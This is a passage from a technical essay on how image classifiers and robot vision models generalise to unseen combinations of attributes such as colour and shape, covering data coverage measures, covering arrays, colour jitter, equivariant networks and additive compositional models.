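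One of their examples is a network that detects sofas. Its average precision, a score on which 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.1 to 1.0 depending on the camera's position. From one side, raising the camera from 30 degrees to 60 lowered the score from 1.0 to 0.1. In another example, researchers pasted a guitar into a photograph of a monkey in the jungle. A network mistook the monkey for a person and the guitar for a bird, presumably because its training pictures had rarely shown monkeys with guitars.

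Yuille and Liu make an exception for tasks with little variation. They expect networks to do very well on medical scans, where the surroundings of an organ hardly change. The pancreas, for example, is always very close to the duodenum. In the formula, an attribute with only one value does not increase the number of cells.

They conclude that vision researchers need other methods rather than a dataset of 10³⁹ pictures. One example is compositional models, which represent objects as parts combined by rules and could therefore learn from a limited number of examples. For testing, they suggest looking for the worst cases instead of averaging over random ones. They call this part of the paper speculative, and they were writing about the networks of 2018.

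The number of pictures depends heavily on the choice of 1,000 values per parameter. Ten values per parameter would give 10¹³ pictures, which is still out of reach, but three would give only about 1.6 million. Two camera angles a fraction of a degree apart give almost the same picture, and Yuille and Liu themselves think that networks interpolate well between the patterns they have seen. The count should therefore include only values different enough that a network cannot interpolate between them, and experiments are needed to find how many there are. The number of pictures still grows exponentially with the number of parameters, as long as each parameter has at least two such values.

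People see perhaps 10⁹ images a year and still cope with new combinations, so a learner does not have to see every combination. Yuille and Liu make the same comparison with human vision and take it as evidence that people learn differently from deep networks.

### Why photographs fill the grid slowly

The figure of 28.8 million assumes that someone fills each cell on purpose. Most large data sets consist of photographs that people took for other reasons, and these fall into the cells very unevenly. If a random photograph belongs to a particular cell with probability p, the chance that N photographs include at least one from that cell is

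1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If one photograph in a million shows a particular combination of object and colour, a random sample needs about 3 million photographs to have a 95% chance of including that combination at least once. For a 95% chance of including it at least 100 times, the sample needs about 117 million.

A cell can be this rare without containing anything unusual. If an object has six attributes, and each independently takes a value found in one photograph out of ten, the combination has a probability of 1/10⁶. A random collection of 28.8 million photographs would contain about 29 pictures of it instead of the intended 100. Real attributes are not independent, which makes some cells much rarer still. Babies and roads are both common in photographs, but Yuille and Liu note that data sets for self-driving cars almost never contain a baby sitting in the road. A system could fail on every such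 picture without visibly changing its average accuracy.

Even if all 288,000 cells of the kitchenware example were equally common, random collection would take about 3.8 million photographs on average to get at least one for every cell, because some cells would get many photographs while others still had none.

Very large collections from the web have the same problem. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tabulated which nouns and adjectives occur together in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images, and found that most of the cells were empty. They give "tiny seat" and "melted apple" as examples of plausible combinations that are rare or missing, and they expect most combinations to remain underrepresented however large data sets become.

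The table probably makes the gaps look somewhat worse than they are. It counts words, and someone who posts a picture of a tiny seat may just write "seat". Some empty cells also describe things that hardly exist, since the nouns in their small example include "cheese" and the adjectives include "electric". But few cells in a grid of objects and colours are impossible, because paint and dye can give almost any manufactured object almost any colour. Uselis and colleagues prove that filling far fewer than all the cells can suffice if a network represents attributes in a suitable way.

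### Covering every pair of values instead

Software engineers also face a number of combinations that multiplies with each new setting. A program with 30 on/off settings has about a billion configurations, too many to test. In pairwise testing, engineers choose a small set of configurations, called a covering array, that includes every pair of values for every two settings. The general version, t-way testing, covers every combination of values for any t settings.

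The same idea works for pictures. Take two classes (cup and plate), two colours (red and blue) and two kinds of lighting (bright and dim). The full grid has eight cells, but four pictures cover every pair:

- a red cup in bright light
- a blue cup in dim light
- a red plate in dim light
- a blue plate in bright light

In the kitchenware example, pairwise coverage needs at least 120 cells, because there are 12 × 10 pairs of colour and class and each picture shows only one of them. The table gives the corresponding lower limit for other values of t. A real covering array may need somewhat more.

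| What the data must cover | Combinations to cover | Fewest possible cells | Pictures at 100 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every single value | 51 | 12 | 1,200 |
| Every pair of values | 1,066 | 120 | 12,000 |
| Every triple of values | 11,676 | 1,200 | 120,000 |
| Every full combination | 288,000 | 288,000 | 28.8 million |

Adding another attribute with ten values multiplies the last row by ten but leaves the lower limit for pairs at 120.

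Pairwise coverage ensures that every colour occurs with every class, so no rule based on colour alone can classify all the training pictures correctly. The same is true of lighting alone or background alone. But a rule that combines two nuisance attributes still can. In the four pictures above, the object is a cup whenever it is red in bright light or blue in dim light, and otherwise it is a plate. This rule fits all four pictures without using shape, but gives the wrong answer in all four missing cells. Ruling it out requires three-way coverage, which here means the full grid. More generally, t-way coverage rules out any shortcut that uses up to t − 1 nuisance attributes and classifies every training picture correctly.

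Simplicity bias may help here, because a rule that combines two attributes in this way is harder to learn than a single cue. Whether the network relies on shape would then depend on how hard shape is to learn.

Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) explain in *TestifAI* that software testers accept small values of t because they assume that most failures involve only a few factors at a time. Even for ordinary software, testing pairs of factors (t = 2) may not be enough. *IWCT 2026*, ICST's announcement of a workshop on combinatorial testing, cites investigations of actual failures as showing that pairwise testing usually falls short.

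### Do pairs predict what happens in larger combinations?

For image classifiers, the evidence depends on whether the goal is to predict average accuracy or to find individual failures. Arif and colleagues tested classifiers on pictures altered in several ways at once, such as by blurring them and changing their brightness. Three kinds of alteration at six levels each (counting "none" as a level) give 6³ = 216 combinations to test. Of these, 91 involve at most two alterations and 125 involve all three.

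If the alterations act independently, the accuracies multiply, so a classifier that is right 90%, 80% and 70% of the time under three separate alterations should be right 50.4% of the time under all three. Since real alterations may interact, Arif and colleagues trained a second model on the results for single alterations and pairs, and used it to predict the results for three or four together. Across four image tasks and one language task, the error in the predicted average accuracy was below 7%, and the method needed 60 to 80% fewer runs of the classifier.

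Wan and Wang (2026), in *M3-Test*, got a less encouraging result on individual questions. They tested four fairly small vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, on 1,500 questions. They distorted the images in five ways and misspelt or badly formatted the text in five ways, each at four strengths, which gave 400 combinations of image and text distortion. For the questions that a model answered correctly in their original form and under each distortion alone, they checked whether it also answered correctly under all 400 combinations.

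One of the models, Qwen2.5-VL, passed all the single tests on 540 questions. It failed only about 0.5% of the joint tests on these questions, but it failed at least one combination for 155 of them, or 29%.

Wan and Wang applied two distortions at a time, treated the kind and strength of each as four factors, and built pairwise covering arrays of 25 conditions. This is the smallest possible size, because the kinds of the first and second distortions alone form 25 pairs. On average, the arrays found 53% of the 155 vulnerable questions, compared with 43% for 25 random conditions and 65% for trying the strongest distortions first. The arrays' results ranged from 51% to 57% across the four models. Ordering the tests by past failures worked better. For Qwen2.5-VL, an order learned from other models' failures found 80%, and one learned from its own failures on other pictures found 81%.

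These two results are compatible. A rare failure in one combination barely affects the average, so results on pairs can predict the average well and still miss the failure. But both experiments test finished models, and they use distortions instead of changes to an object's colour. They do not show how well a network would do if its training data covered every pair.

### Measuring the coverage of training data

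Richard Kuhn and Raghu Kacker of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have worked with researchers at Virginia Tech to adapt these ideas to machine learning. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, they did this because systems such as self-driving cars must work in an enormous range of conditions, and existing measures reveal little about whether tests cover those conditions.

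The basic measure is t-way combinatorial coverage. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

CCᵗ(D) = |Dᵗ| / |Uᵗ|

where Dᵗ is the set of t-way combinations that occur in the data set D and Uᵗ is the set of all valid ones. The restriction to valid combinations leaves out impossible objects. We can apply the measure to the three training sets of cups, plates and bowls, and to Colored MNIST with its two labels and two colours.

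| Training set | Single values covered | Pairs covered |
|---|---|---|
| All-red | 4 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| Colour-coded | 6 of 6 | 3 of 9 |
| Red-cup | 6 of 6 | 7 of 9 |
| Colored MNIST | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The all-red and colour-coded sets have the same pairwise coverage, but blue never appears in the all-red set, while the colour-coded set includes blue and lacks only the combination. The sets therefore differ in their coverage of single values, so both measures are worth reporting.

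Colored MNIST has full coverage on both measures, yet ordinary training fails on it because the pairs occur in the wrong proportions. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain why the analogy with software fails here. Many software faults are deterministic, so a test set needs only one example of the combination that triggers the fault. Training adjusts a model's weights over many examples, so a single blue cup may have almost no effect.

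A pilot study measured how often each combination occurs and tested how uneven frequencies affect performance. Unevenness sometimes improved performance and sometimes reduced it, and adding more data did not necessarily remove the effect. The study used a single data set and several classical learning algorithms, so it is unclear how far the results apply to deep networks trained on pictures.

A related method compares how often each combination occurs in different classes. Badorf, Durso and colleagues (2026) used it in *Explainable Validation and Feature Reduction in Machine Learning* to find combinations that distinguish one class from another, and to choose which features a model should keep. It chose features about as well as principal component analysis, a standard method, and its results were easier to explain. On the colour-coded set, this kind of method would presumably find that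 red distinguishes cups from the other classes. An engineer would still have to decide whether red is a shortcut or part of what makes something a cup, because the frequencies would be the same either way.

Coverage can also compare two data sets, for which Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced a separate measure. For a training set S and a test set T, it is

SDCCᵗ(T, S) = |Tᵗ \ Sᵗ| / |Tᵗ|

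or the share of the combinations in T that never occur in S. If the red-cup set is S and T contains all nine cells, the pairwise value is 2/9, for the green and blue cups. According to *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023), Lanus and her co-authors found that a data set with greater coverage led to a better model.

Cody and colleagues tested this measure on handwritten digits. They trained a network on 9,000 upright digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. They described each picture by four attributes: the digit, whether it contains a closed loop, how much ink it has, and which of 25 regions it falls into when another network compresses the pictures to a few numbers. A picture counted as covered if all six pairs of its attribute values also occurred among the upright digits.

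At 45 degrees, the network classified 49% of the covered pictures correctly but 18% of the uncovered ones. At 90 degrees, the figures were 21% and 9%. Missing pairs were therefore a good sign that a picture would be difficult. Cody and colleagues present this as an answer to critics who had said coverage is unrelated to errors on natural inputs. But the network also misclassified most of the covered pictures at 90 degrees, so a picture with every pair covered was not necessarily one the network would get right.

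The overall measure was less informative than this comparison of individual pictures. Between 5% and 10% of the pairs in the rotated set were missing from training at every angle, even though accuracy fell from 95% at 15 degrees to 17% at 90 degrees. The reverse measure, the share of training pairs missing from the rotated set, rose steadily as accuracy fell.

The choice of attributes also made a large difference. When Cody and colleagues left out the 25 regions, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared, because rotation hardly changes the amount of ink or the presence of a loop. Similarly, if the engineers describe their pictures by class, lighting and background but not colour, a training set of only red objects could reach 100% coverage.

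## The view that colour should be removed by augmentation or design

Filling every cell of the grid makes sense if nobody knows which attributes are irrelevant, but someone who builds a classifier for kitchenware usually knows that a cup can have any colour. They don't need to photograph more cups, because a program can recolour the pictures they already have. They can also design the network so that colour has less influence on its answers.

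On Colored MNIST, using the knowledge that colour is unreliable worked better than having a network learn it from the data. A network given only greyscale digits did better at test than one trained on coloured digits with invariant risk minimisation.

### Colour jitter on one picture

The most common method is colour jitter, which randomly changes the colours of each training picture. It often works with hue, saturation and value (HSV) instead of red, green and blue. Hue is an angle on the colour circle, with red at 0°, green at 120° and blue at 240°. Saturation runs from 0 for grey to 1 for the most vivid colour, and value is the brightness of the strongest channel. Shifting the hue means adding an angle and starting again from zero at 360°, as Lengyel, Strafforello and colleagues explain in *Color Equivariant Convolutional Networks* (2023).

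Suppose one pixel of a red cup has red, green and blue values of 200, 40 and 40, on a scale from 0 to 255.

1. The program converts the pixel to a hue of 0°, a saturation of 0.8 and a value of 0.78.
2. It draws random changes, for example 220° more hue, 10% less saturation and 10% more value, and applies them to every pixel in the picture.
3. This pixel now has a hue of 220°, a saturation of 0.72 and a value of 0.86. Converted back, that is 62, 114 and 220, a medium blue.
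4. The label remains "cup".

The next time this picture comes up in training, the program draws new changes, so the cup might be green or purple. The training objective becomes

min over f of (1/N) Σᵢ Eₜ[ ℓ(f(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ) ]

where xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ its label, ℓ the loss, t a random change of colour and Eₜ the average over all such changes. Ordinary training has the same formula without t. A network that answers "cup" for the red version and "bowl" for the blue one pays a penalty for the second answer. It can get the lowest loss only by giving the right answer for every colour that t can produce, which is invariance to colour within that range.

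The transformation t is not specific to cups, so the same few lines of code can recolour plates, bowls and any class the engineers add later. They therefore no longer have to multiply the number of pictures they need by the number of colours. In the kitchenware example with 12 colours, this reduces the number of cells from 288,000 to 24,000.

Jitter can help with an unseen value as well as an unseen combination, because it can produce colours that are missing from the original photographs. In the all-red set, the blue weights of the linear unit never changed because the blue channel was always empty. After a hue shift, that channel contains silhouettes of cups, plates and bowls, and training can adjust the blue weights to tell them apart.

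Hue shifts remove the colour cue only if they are large enough. In the colour-coded set of red cups, green plates and blue bowls, shifting hues by up to 30° either way spreads the cups from 330° to 30°, the plates from 90° to 150° and the bowls from 210° to 270°. These ranges don't overlap, so hue still identifies every object. The shifts must range up to 180° either way to give each class every hue equally often.

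Jitter that shifts hue and multiplies saturation also can't add colour to white, grey or black pixels. It can turn a red cup blue but not a white cup red, because a white, grey or black pixel has a saturation of zero. The pixel has no hue to shift, and multiplying its saturation still gives zero.

Another problem with jittering the whole picture is that every pixel's hue shifts by the same angle, so the difference in hue between the object and its background stays the same. If all the colour-coded objects stood on an orange table, a network could learn to compare each object's hue with the table's, and this shortcut would still work after any hue shift. It is unclear how often networks learn such comparisons.

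### Greyscale pictures

Converting everything to greyscale avoids random draws altogether. But some of the colour can survive as brightness. A standard conversion formula is

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

which turns pure red into 76, pure green into 150 and pure blue into 29. In the colour-coded set, the shade of grey would then identify the class just as well as the colour did. A plain average of the three channels gives these colours the same grey, but it still makes yellow twice as bright as red.

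One of Lengyel and colleagues' experiments may show this effect. They coloured handwritten digits so that each of the ten classes had its own hue, then varied how closely each digit's colour matched its class hue. A network given greyscale versions classified 89.9% of digits correctly when the hues were fixed and 79.9% when they were practically random. Greyscale can also hide an object completely if it differs from its background in colour but not in brightness.

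Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, reduced a network's dependence on colour less directly. They trained it partly to imitate another network that had learned from an event camera, which records changes in brightness but not colour. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, an ordinary network's accuracy fell from 73.9% on normal photographs to 62.4% on greyscale ones, while the imitating network's fell from 69.7% to 64.6%. The imitating network was 2.2 points better than the ordinary one on greyscale photographs but 4.2 points worse on normal ones, so the method is worthwhile only if engineers expect colours to change a lot.

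### Recolouring only the object

If a program knows which pixels belong to the object, it can leave the background alone. It needs a mask M, a grid with 1 for each pixel of the object and 0 everywhere else. Qi and Yang (2026), in *RoboMP-DINOv2*, recolour a picture x with the formula

x̃ = (1 − M) · x + M · a

where a is a random colour. The same colour fills the whole object, which erases its shading and any pattern on it. On the other hand, this also works on white and black objects, and it breaks the link between an object's colour and its background.

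Most recent studies of recolouring, including Qi and Yang's, involve robots. A robot that learns a task from recordings of a person guiding its movements may fail when the objects have a new colour. In seven simulated settings, Qi and Yang's robots succeeded 72.5% of the time with objects in unseen colours, compared with 35.1% for the best alternative that also used random colours. The two systems also processed the pictures differently, so the gap can't all be attributed to the masked recolouring.

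Generative models can produce more realistic changes. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) first extracts the outlines from every frame of a robot recording. A vision-language model then describes the scene and changes one attribute in the description, such as the colour of a bowl. A video generator redraws the recording from the outlines and the new description, and the robot's recorded movements stay the same.

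One test of recolouring used a real robot arm and 100 recordings of four tasks, all with black objects, which is similar to the all-red case. The robot trained on these recordings failed in all 40 trials with objects in new colours. After retraining with seven recoloured versions of each recording added, it succeeded in 19 of 40 such trials (47.5%), without any new recordings of coloured objects. With black objects it did about as well as before (57.5% against 52.5%).

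Kim and colleagues did not compare their method with colour jitter, arguing that jitter cannot make this kind of change. They are largely right about black objects, which would have stayed black under a hue shift. Their generator also changed much more than the object. Pixels in parts of the picture without the recoloured object changed at least as much as pixels in the parts with it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from variety in the whole scene.

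Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *CRAFT*. They trained a two-armed robot on red objects and tested it on grey ones in three tasks, with 20 trials each.

| Training data | Lifting a roller | Putting cans in a box | Stacking bowls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recordings with colour jitter inside a mask | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Recordings plus generated videos | 18 | 18 | 17 |

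Masked jitter, the less demanding method, raised the total from 3 successes out of 60 to 35, and the generated videos raised it to 53. The comparison favours the videos because there were 1,000 of them per task, while masked jitter was applied to only 50 or 100 recordings. Chen and colleagues also found that the software that drew the masks often missed small or distant objects. Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentron*, point out that editing every frame and camera view separately takes a lot of resources and can make them inconsistent. Their system changes the surroundings but not the objects in the task.

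### Random colours in a simulator

A simulator makes masks unnecessary, because the program draws the objects and can give them any colour. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used a simulator to train a network to find objects on a table. In every training picture, each object had a new random surface: a single colour, a gradient between two colours or a checked pattern. The table, floor and robot also had random surfaces, and the lights and camera moved between pictures. The pictures didn't look realistic, but Tobin and colleagues hoped that, with enough variation in training, the network would handle real scenes as one more variation.

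Since a cube was as likely to be green as red or checked, colour didn't help the network find objects, and it had to rely on their size and shape. Tobin and colleagues tested it on 480 real photographs of eight kinds of geometric object. It located them to within about 1.5 cm on average, although it had never trained on a photograph of the task. Its error in the simulator was 0.3 to 0.5 cm, so some of the difference between simulation and reality remained.

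Later work suggests that texture quality matters. In *Robust Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), high-quality textures worked better than patterns generated by simple rules. A network trained only in simulation also did better than one trained on a limited set of real pictures, and was more robust to changes in the scene's appearance.

Random colours are not always the best choice. *Benchmarking Domain Randomisation for Visual Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2020) varied each target object's colour only around the best estimate of its real colour. This makes sense if the robot will always handle the same red box, because the colour helps it find the box among other objects. The robot would presumably do worse if the box were a different colour.

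### Networks that share what they learn across colours

Lengyel and colleagues built some tolerance to colour into the network itself. A convolutional network moves small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. A filter that has learned to detect the rim of a red cup may not detect the rim of a blue one, so they applied each first-layer filter in three versions, with hues 120° apart. A 120° shift turns red into green, green into blue and blue into red, so the three versions are the same filter with its colour channels swapped round.

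If the linear unit from the all-red example had this design, its blue weights would be copies of the trained red weights instead of untrained initial values. It could then recognise a blue cup without training on anything blue.

This property is called equivariance:

Φ(Tx) = T′Φ(x)

Here Φ is a layer of the network, T is a hue shift of the picture, and T′ is the corresponding change in the layer's output. In this case T′ swaps the outputs of the three versions. Invariance is the special case in which T′ changes nothing. An equivariant layer treats a blue cup like a red one but still records which version of the filter responded, so later layers can use the colour. If the colour isn't needed, engineers can keep only the strongest of the three responses.

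Removing colour hurts accuracy when colour is part of the label. Lengyel and colleagues trained networks to name both a digit and its colour, one of three, which made 30 classes. Some classes had many training pictures and others very few. An ordinary network got 71.6% right and a colour-equivariant one got 91.4%, with the largest gains in the rare classes. A greyscale network got 24.2%, because it couldn't tell the colours apart.

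They also tested networks on photographs, both in their original colours and with the hue of the whole picture shifted by various angles. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first for the original photographs and then for the shifted ones.

| Network | Flowers | Car models | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 / 13.4 | 76.5 / 55.6 | 69.7 / 54.7 |
| Ordinary with jitter | 68.8 / 68.4 | 80.6 / 80.7 | 69.4 / 67.1 |
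| Equivariant | 68.2 / 33.3 | 76.2 / 67.2 | 66.9 / 56.9 |
| Equivariant with jitter | 74.2 / 73.9 | 79.8 / 79.8 | 65.6 / 64.5 |

Jitter was clearly more effective than the equivariant design. It removed nearly all the damage from hue shifts, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy in the original colours by only 0.3 points. The design alone helped much less, partly because it has only three versions of each filter. On the flowers, its accuracy was highest at shifts of 0° and 120° in either direction, and lower in between. The design works best combined with jitter and on pictures where colour matters, such as the flowers. On ImageNet, the fully equivariant network was worse than the ordinary one in the original colours, perhaps because Lengyel and colleagues had to make it narrower to keep the number of weights equal. A version that used the design only in the early layers avoided this loss and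 reached 70.0% accuracy.

More versions of each filter would close the gaps between the angles, but a hue shift other than 120° or 240° can push some values outside the range allowed for a filter or pixel. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) describes a network that avoids invalid filters by shifting the hue of the input picture instead of the hue of the filters.

The table makes jitter look more effective than it is, because the researchers made the shifted test pictures with practically the same operation that jitter uses in training. A real blue cup differs from a hue-shifted red one in its reflections, for instance. The robot experiments are better evidence on this point because they used real objects in new colours, and they showed a large but incomplete improvement.

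### When colour is the signal

All these methods assume that colour doesn't matter, but sometimes it does. It may distinguish a lemon from a lime, or a robot may need it to pick up the right ball. Lengyel and colleagues' results on digits with one hue per class, the ten hues spaced 36° apart, suggest when removing colour helps. When the digits varied only a little from their class's hue, the equivariant network did better than one that ignored hue shifts. Once the standard deviation of hue within each class reached 48°, the network that ignored hue shifts did better, because colour had become mostly noise. In these tests, however, the colours followed the same pattern as in training. If that pattern might change, an engineer could reasonably discard even a very informative colour.

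Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, tested how strong jitter affects a robot whose task depends on colour. They used SmolVLA, a model that produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. The robot had to pick up either a red or a blue ball of the same shape, depending on the instruction, and they ran 80 trials for each version of the training.

The robot succeeded in 78.8% of trials without augmentation. When the training pictures had random hue shifts of up to 180° either way, along with changes in saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness, it succeeded in only 48.8%. When Watanabe and colleagues kept the hue fixed and varied only the other properties, success rose to 95.0%.

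With hue shifts, 90.2% of the robot's failures came from grasping the ball of the wrong colour. It grasped the wrong ball 37 times and succeeded 39 times, about what one would expect if it chose between the colours at random. It could still pick up a ball but could no longer select the right one by colour. Without augmentation it took the wrong ball only twice, and with the hue fixed it never did.

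Keeping the hue fixed can only preserve an ability that the model already has or can learn from the recordings. A second model, π0.5, succeeded in 47.5% of the trials without augmentation, 40.0% with hue shifts and 51.3% with the hue fixed. In all three cases, it usually failed by taking the wrong ball. Watanabe and colleagues suspect that its earlier training caused this.

The usual tests would not have revealed the damage. In a simulated set of tasks that rarely depend on colour alone, SmolVLA succeeded 89.4% of the time without augmentation and 89.8% with hue shifts. When Watanabe and colleagues gave it greyscale pictures, the version without augmentation fell to 10.0%, while the version with hue shifts still reached 90.5%. The second result is good if the robot is meant to ignore colour, but it also gives warning of the trouble with the two balls.

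Fixing the hue does not protect every colour distinction either. Red and pink have similar hues and differ mainly in saturation, which still varied in training. On a task with red and pink objects, the robot trained with fixed hue succeeded in 82.5% of trials, compared with 50.0% for the one trained with hue shifts. If hue never changes in training, a model that has seen only red cups also learns nothing about blue ones, so engineers can't use the same setting both to preserve colour and to make it irrelevant.

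They can, however, change the label along with the colour. Kim and colleagues did this in another experiment, in which a robot had learned from 43 recordings to pick up a red cube. They recoloured the cube blue in copies of the recordings and changed "red" to "blue" in the instructions. They then put a red and a blue cube on the table and asked for the blue one. The robot trained on the original recordings failed all 21 trials, and the one trained with the recoloured copies succeeded in 9. The second robot succeeded less often on the original task, in 10 of 20 trials compared with 14 for the first, although with so few trials this could be chance.

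Another option is to limit jitter to colour changes that real lighting can produce. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) proposes this for self-supervised training, in which a network learns without labels, often by matching different altered copies of a picture. Standard colour jitter makes such a network worse at tasks that need colour. With the proposed jitter, a red apple looks as it might under a warmer or cooler lamp, but it doesn't turn blue.

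### Classes that gain and classes that lose

Even in a single classifier, colour may matter for some classes and not for others. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, give a general condition for when augmentation is safe. Let f* be the true rule that assigns labels to pictures. An augmentation preserves the labels if

Σᵢ Eₜ[ ‖yᵢ − f*(t(xᵢ))‖² ] = 0

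which means that every altered picture still deserves its original label. If this isn't so, and the network fits all the altered pictures perfectly, it must have learned a wrong rule. For cups, any hue shift meets the condition. For lemons, a shift towards green does not.

Nobody can compute f*, so Balestriero and colleagues measured how many altered photographs six trained networks still recognised. Strong colour jitter made little difference for some classes, but even mild jitter reduced accuracy for others. The networks largely agreed on which classes these were. But the results depend on what the networks had learned as well as on the classes themselves. If all six had learned that cups are red, they would fail on a blue cup, and recolouring cups would wrongly appear unsafe.

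Their best-known result is that cropping, which keeps only a random part of each picture, improved average accuracy on ImageNet but reduced accuracy on the class "barn spider" from 68% to 46%. Leaving out cropping for the classes it harmed didn't help.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, found that much of this harm came from the labels. Many ImageNet photographs fit more than one class, but the original labels allow only one. With labels that accept every plausible answer, the average drop in accuracy across the 50 worst-affected classes was 1 point instead of 5. Under these labels, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping.

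Some of the harm was real, though, and Kirichenko and colleagues explained why exempting the harmed classes from augmentation had not helped. A close crop of a car may show only a wheel, so the network learns to label wheels as cars, including those in pictures from the class "wheel". The remedy is to crop the car pictures less, not the wheel pictures. Changing the augmentation for a few such classes raised accuracy on the harmed ones by 2.5%. The same reasoning should apply to colour. If hue shifts turn lemons green, the network will mistake limes for lemons, and exempting limes from the shifts won't prevent it.

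They also tried colour jitter on ImageNet, with mild changes applied to half of the pictures. Average accuracy rose by 0.1%. Most classes benefited, but a considerable number got worse, and stronger or more frequent jitter lowered the average. The gain was much smaller than on hue-shifted pictures because ImageNet's test photographs have much the same colours as its training photographs, so tolerance to new colours helps little. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) introduced a training method, set up as a game between two players, that reduced the uneven effects across classes on five data sets.

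These objections to hue shifts matter little for a classifier of cups, plates and bowls, because none of those classes depends on colour, but a list of 1,000 classes will nearly always include some that do.

### Attributes that are harder to simulate

Augmentation only helps with the changes that it simulates, so someone has to realise that colour is a problem before they can use jitter to solve it. Lengyel and colleagues also trained a network with AugMix, a popular method that blends several altered copies of a picture. It raised accuracy on the original flowers from 66.8% to 75.5%, but when the hues were shifted, the network still classified only 16.0% correctly.

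Kim and colleagues leave part of this decision to a model, which uses each scene to choose what to change from six kinds of attribute that the researchers listed. The chosen changes don't always appear in the pictures. The model often edited words about lighting, yet the robot became no better at handling changes in lighting, possibly because the video generator doesn't follow such words closely.

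Hue is one of the easiest attributes to simulate, since a program can compute a pixel's new colour without any information about the object. Lighting is harder to simulate. When Chen and colleagues tested their robot under coloured lamps, ordinary colour jitter raised its successes from 4 to 30 out of 60, and generated videos with shadows and reflections raised them to 43.

To create a new viewpoint, a program has to show parts of the object that the photograph doesn't contain. If the handle is behind the cup, no arithmetic on the pixels can reveal it. Chen and colleagues needed a simulator and three-dimensional models of the objects to produce new viewpoints. Their robot's successes from unfamiliar camera positions rose from 11 to 55 out of 60, compared with 28 using a tool that creates new views from single pictures.

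Material is difficult for a similar reason. A steel cup reflects the room around it and a glass one shows what is behind it, so a program that turns china into steel needs information about the surroundings or has to invent them. Kim and colleagues' generator can draw a metal bowl in place of a plain one, but their tests with real robots changed only the colour. Generative models might also learn such changes from classes with many pictures and apply them to classes with fewer, if the same changes work for both.

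If engineers could simulate new colours and backgrounds for their kitchenware but nothing else, the photographer would need to cover only 2,400 combinations of class, material, lighting and viewpoint instead of all 288,000 cells. At the same pace, this would take about four weeks instead of nine years.

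## The view that a few combinations can be enough

The photographer may not need even those 2,400 combinations. If blue changes a cup the same way it changes a plate, pictures of red cups, red plates and blue plates contain enough information to work out what a blue cup looks like. The number of combinations the data must cover would then depend on the sum of the number of values each attribute can take, instead of the product.

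### Computing a missing cell

Suppose some quantity q has a value for every combination of shape and colour, and this value is always the sum of one part for the shape and one for the colour:

q(shape, colour) = a(shape) + b(colour)

The quantity could be a score inside a classifier or one of the numbers in a network's factorised representation of a picture. Three combinations are then enough to compute a fourth:

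q(cup, blue) = q(cup, red) − q(plate, red) + q(plate, blue)

The parts for "red" and "plate" are each added once and subtracted once, so they cancel and leave a(cup) + b(blue).

The sum has to hold for something the network computes from the pixels, because it doesn't hold for the raw pixels themselves. If we take a picture of a pure red cup on a black background, subtract a red plate and add a blue one, we get a blue plate with the remains of a cup in the red channel.

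For a larger grid, we can draw the training data as a graph, with shapes on one side, colours on the other and a line for each pair that occurs in training. We can compute the value for a missing pair whenever a path connects its shape to its colour. We add the value for the first line on the path, subtract the second, add the third, and so on. In the example above, the path runs from cup to red to plate to blue.

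Ten shapes and 12 colours make 22 points, and connecting them takes at least 21 lines. So 21 well-chosen cells can replace all 120. For example, the photographer could photograph plates in all 12 colours and the other nine shapes only in red. At 100 pictures per cell, that is 2,100 pictures instead of 12,000. A thirteenth colour would require one more cell instead of ten.

If no path connects the shape to the colour, the data don't determine the missing value. Suppose every cup in the training pictures is red and no other object is. We can then add 5 to the part for "cup" and subtract 5 from the part for "red". This raises the value for blue cups by 5 but leaves the value for red cups the same, so the fit to the training pictures doesn't change.

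The three training sets of cups, plates and bowls look quite different as graphs.

- **All-red:** all three shapes connect to red, but green and blue have no lines, so we can't compute anything about a blue cup.
- **Colour-coded:** the graph consists of three separate pairs, so we can't compute any of the six missing combinations.
- **Red-cup:** seven lines connect all six points, so we can compute both green cups and blue cups.

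Two more cells would be enough to fix either of the first two sets. The all-red set needs one green object and one blue one, and the colour-coded set needs, for instance, green cups and blue plates.

The red-cup set shows that connected data are not enough on their own. It contains everything needed to compute a blue cup, but after ordinary training, blue still counts as evidence against "cup". The 21-cell design has the same problem. Every object in it that isn't red is a plate, so a network trained on it with ERM could easily learn that rule and classify a blue cup as a plate. The training method therefore has to use the additive structure.

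### Attributes as energies

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, developed both a theory and a training method based on this idea. They assume that pictures follow an additive energy distribution:

p(x | z) = exp(−E₁(x, z₁) − … − Eₘ(x, zₘ)) / Z(z)

Here x is a picture and z is its list of m attribute values. The energy Eᵢ(x, zᵢ) is low if the picture fits the value zᵢ, and Z(z) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Because the energies are added, a picture is likely under "blue cup" only if it fits both "blue" and "cup". Each energy can be any function of the whole picture, so the attributes' effects on the pixels don't have to add up.

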